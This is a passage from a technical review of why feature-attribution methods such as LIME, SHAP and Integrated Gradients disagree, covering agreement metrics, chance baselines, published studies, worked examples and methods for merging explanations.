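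- *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign. Income and debt do, but savings does not, so it is also 2/4.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign. Only income qualifies, which gives 1/4.

The other two measures apply to any set of features the user chooses, here all six. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features, then

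$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{6 \times 35} = 0.6 .$$

*Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Explainer B moves job tenure ahead of debt, savings and age. It also moves savings ahead of debt. These changes reverse 4 of the 15 pairs, so the agreement is 11/15, or 0.73.

The same two explanations can score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the measure, so an agreement rate means little unless the measure is named. Rank agreement is especially strict. Suppose a second explainer moves the last of 20 features to the top and leaves the rest in order. Every other feature drops one place, so rank agreement for the top ten is zero, although feature agreement is still 0.9 and the rank correlation is 0.71.

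### Results for tabular data, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For the methods that rely on sampling, they generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so random noise should account for little of the disagreement they found.

The two tabular datasets were German Credit, which has 20 attributes, and COMPAS, which has seven for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. Models trained on COMPAS predicted whether a commercial tool used by American judges would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, which means that the two explainers' feature rankings were closer to opposite than to identical.

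The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Only the second pair multiplies gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, and it was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS.

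The researchers also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. For each pair of explainers, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two explanations had the highest rank correlation. In 68% of their answers, participants still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

The text experiment used AG News, a collection of news articles, and a neural network that assigned each text to one of four topics. Each word was a feature, and the top-$k$ measures covered 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. The plain gradient and gradient times input disagreed strongly on the tabular data but had a feature agreement of 0.61 here, so two methods that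 conflict on one type of data may match fairly well on another.

The images produced both the highest and the lowest agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP worked on regions of each photograph, taken from existing maps of the objects in it. Their rank correlation was 0.90, their feature agreement was 0.95 and even their signed rank agreement was 0.82. The gradient methods worked on single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

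Comparing heat maps pixel by pixel can make two similar ones look unrelated. For example, an image might have eight pixels, four showing a dog and four showing grass. One method gives a score of 2 to the first and third dog pixels and 0 to the rest, while another gives 2 to the second and fourth dog pixels and 0 to the rest. Both give the dog a total of 4 and the grass 0, so they agree perfectly about the regions, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores is −0.33.

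This effect may explain some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.001, but the study can't show how much, because the methods and the feature size both changed. A cleaner test would add up the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores within each region and compare the totals.

Sarpong and Commey say that Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across their whole study. Krishna and colleagues do not state such a figure in their text, and it would be hard to interpret because the results vary so much with the data and the methods.

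### How much agreement chance produces

Two explainers that ranked features at random would still sometimes agree. If there are $n$ features, any feature in one top-$k$ list has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the other, so the average feature agreement is $k/n$. The average rank agreement is $1/n$ for any $k$, because the second list has a 1 in $n$ chance of putting the same feature in a given position. If the signs are also random, the signed versions of these two measures average half as much.

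| Measure | Random average | COMPAS, top 5 of 7 | German Credit, top 5 of 20 | AG News, top 11 of about 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $k/n$ | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | $1/n$ | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | $k/2n$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | $1/2n$ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

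On COMPAS, feature agreement for the top five can never fall below 0.6. Each list leaves out only two of the seven features, so the lists must share at least three. Random lists share three features with probability 10/21, four with probability 10/21 and all five with probability 1/21, which gives the average of 0.71. A score of 0.8 sounds high but is only 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

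$$\frac{0.8 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.3 .$$

Krishna and colleagues observe that, on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures. These two measures also have the highest scores expected by chance, so we can learn little about the explainers from that ordering.

For AG News, correcting for chance makes the agreement look stronger instead. A rank agreement of 0.1 means that explainers put the same word in the same position only one time in ten, but that is about four times the chance level of 0.02.

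The number of features also complicates comparisons between datasets. Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit shows more disagreement than COMPAS because 20 features allow more possible orders than seven. But the rank agreement expected by chance also falls, from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20, so some of the difference could arise even if the explainers were equally consistent on both datasets. Rank correlation is a better measure for such comparisons because its chance level is always zero. Krishna and colleagues also found that rank agreement on COMPAS fell as $k$ increased. Chance does not explain this drop, since the chance level is 1/7 for every $k$, so the methods did match better at the top of the list than further down.

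When $k$ equals the number of features, feature agreement is always 1. *MCIR* (2026), which presents a new attribution method, leaves out the top-20 overlap for one dataset because it had exactly 20 features. The paper also uses a measure that compares groups of correlated features, so two lists can match even if one contains a person's salary and the other their income tax. This is the tabular counterpart of comparing image regions instead of pixels, and the score depends on how strongly two features must be correlated to share a group.

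Random rankings are also a weak baseline. If income is the most important feature for nearly every applicant, two explainers will often both rank it first, even if neither captures anything specific to the applicant being explained. A stricter baseline would compare one method's explanation of one applicant with the other method's explanation of a different applicant. Higher agreement when both methods explain the same applicant would show that they respond to the same individual details.

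Many explainers can give different results when rerun on the same prediction, which limits how often two methods can be expected to agree. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same models and predictions, each time with a different random sample of 100 records for masking. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. If SHAP and LIME gave different top features 43% of the time on that model, SHAP's own noise might account for the whole mismatch. The same kind of network gave much steadier results on German Credit, where the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

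Someone comparing two explainers should therefore run each several times. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) includes such a check in a study of how sorting numerical features into bins affects explanations. Using five or more bins changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME on the same data did.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies use different measures, so their rates can't be compared directly with those of Krishna and colleagues. Most also report raw agreement without giving the level expected by chance.

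*PLEX* (2025) compares a new explainer for language-model classifiers with LIME on the task of detecting emotions in sentences. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. The overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose as the lists grew longer. The paper interprets this rise as a sign that the methods converge on a broader set of important words. But part of the rise is due to chance, since two random ten-word lists from a 20-word sentence would share half their words on average.

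In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) ran five explainers on a language model that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. They compared the explainers' lists of top 20 tokens (words or parts of words) using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. This index is usually lower than feature agreement. For example, two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens have a feature agreement of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 10/30, or 0.33.

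Agreement in that study was weakest for general conditions, a catch-all category that the model also handled worst. The model recognised only 6% of the abstracts in that category, compared with at least 74.5% in each of the other four. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement between explainers tracks the model's performance, but five categories, one of them extreme, are weak evidence for a general relationship.

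In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients each ranked a set of candidate explanations for 10,880 question-answering examples. The two methods ranked the same candidate first only about 20% of the time. This rate is not comparable with the rates for words, because the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of candidates. With five candidates, picking at random would also give 20% agreement.

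The chance calculation also helps interpret the results for Pratama and Tseng's credit-risk model, where SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall but only one of their top three. With 17 features, two random top-ten lists share 5.9 features on average and eight or more about 5% of the time, so the eight shared features are moderately good evidence that the methods agree on which features matter. Two random top-three lists share at least one feature 46% of the time, so the single shared feature in the top three is no evidence of agreement.

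Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, looked at models that draw on several linked database tables. They tested four ways of scoring how important each column is to a model's predictions as a whole:

- replacing one column at a time with a typical value
- two different approximations of Shapley values
- *mask learning*, which searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions

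The first three methods often gave very similar results, while mask learning frequently differed. Those three fill in missing columns the same way, which may partly explain their agreement. The methods also agreed more when the model predicted a number than when it predicted a category. The number of columns does not explain this difference, because each of the four databases had one task of each kind.

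Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also report that, for models predicting a number, agreement grew as they included more of the ranking. Here the measure itself is partly responsible. It adds up the differences in rank, treating everything outside the top $k$ as tied, and divides by the total for two lists with nothing in common. With $n$ columns and no ties within the top $k$, that total comes to $kn$. If $q = k/n$ is the share of columns included, random rankings score about

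$$q - \frac{q^2}{3},$$

which is 0.05 when the comparison covers the top 5% of columns, 0.42 for the top half and 0.67 for all of them. A similarity of 0.7 would be impressive for the top 5% and almost meaningless for the full list.

Similar methods also tend to agree outside feature attribution. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods for tracing a language model's output back to examples in its training data. Methods of the same type, such as those based on gradients or those based on shared words, ranked the examples similarly, but methods of different types did not. Agreement among three gradient methods is therefore weaker support for a result than agreement among three methods of different types.

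The highest recent figure for agreement between SHAP and LIME comes from *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026). They built a system that looks for stolen credentials in Amazon's cloud service, and report that the two methods agreed on the top three of eight features in 91.4% of 500 cases. They don't say whether the order had to match, but the rate is far above chance either way. Two random rankings would have the same top three features in 1 case out of 56, and in the same order in 1 out of 336.

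But SHAP and LIME explained different models. SHAP explained an XGBoost classifier, which had learned from labelled examples of risky activity, while LIME explained an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual records without using labels. Pandey and colleagues describe the result as consistency "across model architectures". So the 91.4% doesn't measure how often SHAP and LIME agree about one model's prediction, and it can't be compared with the rates from Krishna and colleagues.

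*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that make matching predictions and found that the explanations can still differ. But changing the model can matter less than changing the explainer. SHAP's rankings for the five smaller models inside Pratama and Tseng's credit model had an average Kendall's τ of 0.78 with one another, compared with 0.43 between SHAP and LIME on the whole model.

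The high agreement in the cloud study may be partly due to its data. All 8,500 records were synthetic, and the simulated attacks may have stood out on a few features that any detector would pick up. The team used LIME for the Isolation Forest because they considered SHAP's fast method for tree models unsuitable. KernelSHAP works on any model, so running it on the same 500 cases would have allowed a direct comparison with LIME.

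## Why do methods disagree when the model is the same?

Krishna and colleagues removed most of the random noise from their comparisons and still found strong disagreement, so much of the disagreement must have another cause. Often both explanations are correct but measure different things about the model, and people read them as if they measured the same thing. Three formulas simple enough to check by hand show how this can happen.

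### A feature whose effect has levelled off

Suppose a lender calculates a score from years in the current job, $x_1$, and savings in thousands of dollars, $x_2$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2 .$$

An applicant gets one point for the first year in the job and none for later years. An applicant with three years in the job and \$1,000 in savings scores 1.5.

The gradient at (3, 1) is (0, 0.5), because a little more time in the job changes nothing and each extra thousand dollars adds half a point.

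Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero follows the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The slope for $x_1$ is 1 over the first third of that line, until the job reaches one year, and 0 after that. The attributions are therefore

$$(3-0)\times\tfrac{1}{3} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-0)\times 0.5 = 0.5 .$$

Shapley values from the same baseline are also (1, 0.5). The score is a sum of two separate parts, so adding the job raises it by 1 whether or not savings are already present.

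The gradient ranks savings first and makes the job look irrelevant, while the other two methods rank the job first. Running the model confirms both results. A fourth year in the job would leave the score at 1.5, and removing all three years would lower it to 0.5. An applicant needs the gradient to find out how to raise the score and the other methods to find out where the 1.5 points came from.

SmoothGrad's result depends on how much noise the user adds, as the loan example shows. If the noise in $x_1$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average slope is the probability that the noise moves $x_1$ from three years to below one. This probability is $\Phi(-2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The job therefore gets a score of 0.02 when $\sigma$ is one year and 0.31 when it is four years.

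### A different baseline

Now take an even simpler model, $f = x_1$, and an applicant with $x_1 = 3$. Both Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the feature its value minus the baseline:

- from a baseline of 0, the attribution is $3 - 0 = +3$
- from a baseline of 5, it is $3 - 5 = -2$

Three years in a job count in the applicant's favour when compared with no years, but against the applicant when compared with five. Most of the people Krishna and colleagues interviewed counted such reversals as disagreement.

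Ordinary settings can easily produce this disagreement. People often run Integrated Gradients from an input of all zeros and SHAP from a sample of the training data. If the average applicant has been in the job for five years, the two methods will give opposite signs for this model. Rescaling the data can have the same effect. Standardising the inputs moves the average to zero, so a baseline of zero then means five years in the job instead of none.

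Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients gave most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline was zero or the mean. They regard this as correct behaviour unless a researcher doesn't report the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. That seems right, although some baselines are still poor choices. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even if the model recognises the object by its black outline.

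### Two features with the same information

For the third example, keep the model $f = x_1$ and add a feature $x_2$ that is an exact copy of $x_1$. Both have a mean of zero, and the input is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Marginal SHAP works as in the surrogate example. Conditional SHAP fills in a missing feature only from cases that match the features already present. The average outputs are:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
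|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal masking, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). With conditional masking, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the attributions average to (0.5, 0.5).

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP can matter a lot. Suppose $x_1$ is a neighbourhood rating and $x_2$ is a code for ethnic group that matches it perfectly. Marginal SHAP shows that the model doesn't use ethnic group, while conditional SHAP shows that ethnic group is as good a guide to the model's output as the rating is. Both results are correct. An auditor looking for direct use of a protected trait needs the marginal values, and one looking for proxies has reason to look at the conditional values.

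Conditional masking avoids the impossible inputs that marginal masking creates, but it requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are many features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "the Shapley value of a feature" is underdetermined until the researcher specifies which kind of Shapley value they mean.

### Explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace such differences to two choices. They show that eight common explainers all fit a simple model $g$ to the original model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

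$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the random change that creates altered inputs, so its distribution sets the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on those inputs. Squared error compares the two models' outputs, while gradient matching compares their slopes. In all eight cases $g$ is linear, and its weights are the explanation.

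| Explainer | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Normal noise, shrinking to nothing | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous inputs) | Normal noise | Squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradient matching |
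| LIME | Features switched on or off, with LIME's weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Squared error |

In the job example, the gradient corresponds to the approximation $1 + 0.5x_2$, which is exact for everyone with at least a year in the job and one point too high for someone who has just started. Integrated Gradients corresponds to $x_1/3 + 0.5x_2$, which is exact for the applicant and the baseline but two thirds of a point too low for someone with one year in the job.

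If time in the job ranges from zero to three years, every linear formula is off by at least a third of a point somewhere in that range. Han and colleagues generalise this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the original model and the best simple model. This is because the explanation must be that far off for some input, so any neighbourhood containing that input has an error at least that large.

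The theorem is trivial if the original model is linear, because the distance is then zero. It also doesn't show that anyone cares about the bad neighbourhood. But it does mean there is no point in looking for the best explainer before choosing a neighbourhood.

Even on a linear model, two explainers can disagree because their scores are on different scales. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP with a baseline of zero give (2, 5). The gradient is each feature's effect per unit, and the other two methods multiply that effect by the feature's change from the baseline, which reverses the ranking here. This probably explains much of why Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad but not with Integrated Gradients.

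Han and colleagues found the same split when they explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimated life expectancy from data on countries' health and economies. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar results to each other. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second group with similar results.

They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they replaced those features with zero, the larger group of methods did best, but when they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. So a test of faithfulness can favour an explainer simply because both alter inputs in the same way.

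Han and colleagues suggest preferring explainers that recover the original model when it is simple enough. For continuous data, that favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The check is sensible, but Integrated Gradients fails it on linear models only because it multiplies by the input, which is what someone would want in order to divide the model's score among its inputs. The account also omits some popular methods, including Grad-CAM.

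### Masking and interactions

Another account focuses on explainers that mask features. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) sort these explainers by how they fill in missing features (from a baseline, marginally or conditionally) and by how they treat interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on two or more features together, such as the term $x_1x_2$.

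They distinguish three ways of measuring a feature's effect:

- The *pure* effect is the change from adding the feature when all the others are missing. It leaves out interactions.
- The *partial* effect is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved.
- The *full* effect is the change from removing the feature when all the others are present. It includes every interaction in full, as occlusion does.

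Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build a definition of disagreement on this. For two explanations of the same kind (both local, say, and both about single features), they count a difference as disagreement only if it comes from the masking or from the treatment of interactions. One of their examples is the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is equally often 1 and −1, independently of $x_1$. With marginal masking, the pure effect of $x_1$ is zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel. The full effect is $3x_1x_2$. For an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the pure effect is therefore 0, the Shapley value −1.5 and the full effect −3. Among inputs with $x_2 = 1$, all three measures give $3x_1$, and GRANITE looks for regions like this in which explanations agree.

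Real models show the same kind of conflict. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model that rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" positive. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. It lowered the score by itself but raised the score together with "bad" or "enjoyable". Someone who saw only the two signs might conclude that one of the methods was faulty.

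Masking and interactions can also combine. In the exact-copy example, conditional masking gives pure effects of (1, 1), because either feature alone reveals the output, and full effects of (0, 0), because removing either feature loses nothing while the other remains. Including the two kinds of SHAP value, the model $f = x_1$ has four different attributions for a single input, all calculated correctly.

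Herbinger and colleagues say disagreement arises "solely" from these two sources, which is true within their definition, but that definition leaves out a lot. The job example has no interactions, and its conflict doesn't depend on correlation between features, yet the gradient and the Shapley value disagree. In the earlier loan example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley approach used the same baseline but disagreed because of the path between baseline and input. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers LIME and gradient methods only partly and counterfactuals not at all.

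### What the impossibility theorem proves

Papers on disagreement often cite a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, and some misstate it. The theorem is about whether an attribution can tell someone how the model's output changes as one feature moves within a chosen range around its current value. It applies to methods with two properties:

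- *completeness*: the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline
- *linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Consider three models with a single feature, each explained at $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0:

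| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $x$ up to 2, then $4 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every case, so the attribution cannot show whether the output is rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour whose attribution is that number.

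Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls. Let $a$ be the user's lowest probability of being right for any rising model, and $b$ the lowest for any falling model. Then

$$a + b \le 1 .$$

If a rising model and a falling model have the same attribution, the user says "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. So $a$ is at most $p$, $b$ is at most $1 - p$, and $a + b$ is at most 1. Tossing a coin reaches this limit with $a = b = 0.5$, so in this worst-case sense the attribution is no better than guessing. The same holds for other questions about behaviour near the input, such as whether the model responds to the feature at all.

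The theorem assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with a suitable shape elsewhere, which is true of reasonably large neural networks but not of linear models. It also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The theorem doesn't cover every explainer, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is enough to answer such questions perfectly for small enough changes.

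The theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) therefore misstates it as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". The theorem also doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey say it does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on all three models in the table, yet neither shows whether the output is rising or falling. This is more worrying for anyone using several explainers as a cross-check, because two complete and linear methods can agree without being informative about small changes.

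Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. They proved that for one simple family of formulas, the attribution and the slope have different signs 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

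These tests changed each feature by up to 10% of its range, which suits local methods. SHAP is meant to divide up a score relative to a baseline, and the tests don't show that it fails at this. The image tests also changed one pixel at a time, and few people want to know the effect of a single pixel.

Users who want to know the effect of a change can measure it by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a set of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

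*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that local explanations of complex models reveal nothing about the decision function unless the user also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs.

### Random noise

Some conflicts come from error. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) separates "unstable" explanations, where one explainer gives conflicting results, from "incompatible" ones, where different explainers conflict with each other. Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs of KernelSHAP, each with a different random sample, are an example of instability.

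More sampling reduces noise, but it doesn't remove disagreement caused by different definitions. In the example of the exact copy, suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 and marginal SHAP estimates the average from 100 random records. The attribution for $x_1$ is then 1 minus the sample mean, which falls between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 95% of runs. With 10,000 records, that range narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02. Conditional SHAP instead approaches 0.5 as the number of records grows.

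Some explainers have no such noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, the March 2026 study of models with matching predictions, reran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got identical results. Two people can still get different results from methods with the same name. Bove and colleagues point out that software packages implement the same definition differently and that many explainers have settings users don't understand or know about.

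### Different models trained on the same data

Explanations can also disagree because they describe two different models, which is easy to overlook when the models make the same predictions. In the surrogate example, the two models gave nearly the same outputs, but SHAP correctly assigned all the attribution to $x_1$ for one and to $x_2$ for the other.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures how much this matters. Its author trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared SHAP rankings only for cases where all five models predicted the same class. These were 68% of the test cases and gave 93,510 comparisons. The mean rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of all comparisons.

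This is partly because logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the features, so it can't represent interactions unless someone adds them by hand. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, regardless of the other features' values. A tree-based model can learn that a feature matters only in combination with another, and its SHAP values reflect that.

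For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both an XGBoost model and a logistic regression classified as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the XGBoost model and age in the logistic regression. In a dataset on income, the two models' top three features differed for 199 of 200 people. Sex was often in the logistic regression's top three but not in XGBoost's, so the result of an audit for sex discrimination could depend on which model the auditor explained.

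These figures have two limitations. Predictions counted as the same if they gave the same class, so a probability of 51% matched one of 99%, and it is hardly surprising that explanations of those two numbers differ. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the explainer changed along with the model.

The type of model doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. In a smaller comparison that included neural networks, the mean correlation between two networks was only 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model. The study attributes this to the random starting points of training.

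To rule out randomness in training, the author also compared pairs of XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed, and found a correlation of exactly 1. But the main experiments used default settings, and XGBoost's defaults don't sample records or features at random. If this comparison used the same settings, changing the seed would have had little or no effect, and the models in each pair may have been identical.

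Caraker and colleagues found much less stability when they retrained models with new seeds. The overall SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that, with correlated features, no ranking based on a single model can have all three of these properties:

- *faithful*: it matches what that model does
- *stable*: it stays the same after retraining
- *complete*: it ranks every pair of features

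The proof starts with two features that are nearly interchangeable. Training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would have to reverse between the two models, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the two features unranked. In one example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times, and the main driver is income about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

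Agreement between explainers on one model doesn't guarantee that the explanation will hold after retraining. LIME and SHAP might agree completely that income drove a refusal, but retraining the model on the same data could still give a different reason.

### A defect or a source of information?

Many researchers treat disagreement as a problem to remove. Bove and colleagues describe studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust, or led them to pick an explainer because it was popular. A dishonest organisation can also easily choose the explanation that suits it. In the baseline example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant either that three years in a job counted for them or that it counted against them.

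Other researchers see disagreement as useful. Bove and colleagues cite work that uses it to find weaknesses in a model, and proposals to treat it as a measure of uncertainty. They are sceptical of training models to make LIME and SHAP agree, since explainers are supposed to reveal something about the model rather than shape it. Rewarding agreement might also flatten out real patterns that the model needs, because many methods agree more closely on models without sharp bends or interactions.

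Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict is informative only if the methods share the same baseline, masking, path and neighbourhood. This condition is right for catching a faulty explainer, but it seems too strict for learning about the model. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two explanations use the same masking and differ only in how they treat interactions, the gap between them is a weighted sum of those interactions. Similarly, the gap in the job example shows that the benefit of staying in the job has levelled off, and the gap between marginal and conditional SHAP shows that the model's features overlap.

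A disagreement between methods can help a user who knows which setting differs. A data scientist who changes one setting at a time, for example, can learn from each change. A customer who receives two conflicting lists of reasons can't learn from the conflict without knowing what caused it, so for the customer it is a defect even if both lists are accurate.

Treating disagreement as uncertainty is harder to defend. In the job example, the explanations disagree even though the score is exactly 1.5 and both explanations are exact. Methods can disagree widely about a model whose predictions are all correct, and they can also agree when a prediction is wrong. Large disagreements are a reason to look for interactions, correlated features or levelled-off effects, but they don't by themselves make the prediction less likely to be correct.

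## How can conflicting explanations be reconciled?

Most proposals merge the conflicting explanations into one. Others divide the inputs into groups where the explainers agree, or retrain the model until they do. Each approach assumes something about why the explanations differ.

### Putting attributions on one scale

Different explainers give attributions in different units, so merging them starts with rescaling. *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations* (Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa, 2021) divides each explainer's attributions by their largest absolute value, so that the strongest feature scores 1 or −1. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) divides by the sum of the absolute values. Both formulas keep the signs and leave zeros unchanged.

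Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, compare three other formulas, which use statistics from all of an explainer's attributions across a dataset:

- *normal standardisation*: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation
- *robust standardisation*: subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, so that extreme values matter less
- *second-moment scaling*: divide by the standard deviation without subtracting anything (for images, they average the standard deviation over the colour channels)

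The two formulas with a subtraction can change an attribution's sign. For example, if an explainer's mean attribution is 0.2, subtracting that mean makes a feature's attribution of +0.1 negative, even though the feature counted in favour of the prediction.

Min-max scaling, which Bobek and colleagues also use, has a similar problem. It subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, which turns attributions of (−1, 0, 3) into (0, 0.25, 1). The feature that counted against the prediction now scores zero, and the feature with no effect scores 0.25. Dividing without subtracting is safer for attributions with signs.

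Scaling each explanation separately also hides the size of its attributions. Attributions of (0.001, 0.002) and (1, 2) both become (1/3, 2/3), so an explainer that measured almost no effect counts as much as one that measured a large effect.

### Averaging, dividing by the spread and multiplying

Suppose three explainers give these attributions for one loan applicant, already scaled to sum to 1:

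| Feature | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Savings | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The simplest rule is to average them. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, call this AGG-Mean. With $J$ explainers, where $\phi_i^{(j)}$ is explainer $j$'s attribution for feature $i$, the merged attribution is

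$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\phi_i^{(j)} .$$

This gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), so income and debt tie for first. If we first divide each explainer's attributions by its largest one, the averages are (0.72, 0.64, 0.60) and income comes first. The ranking can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

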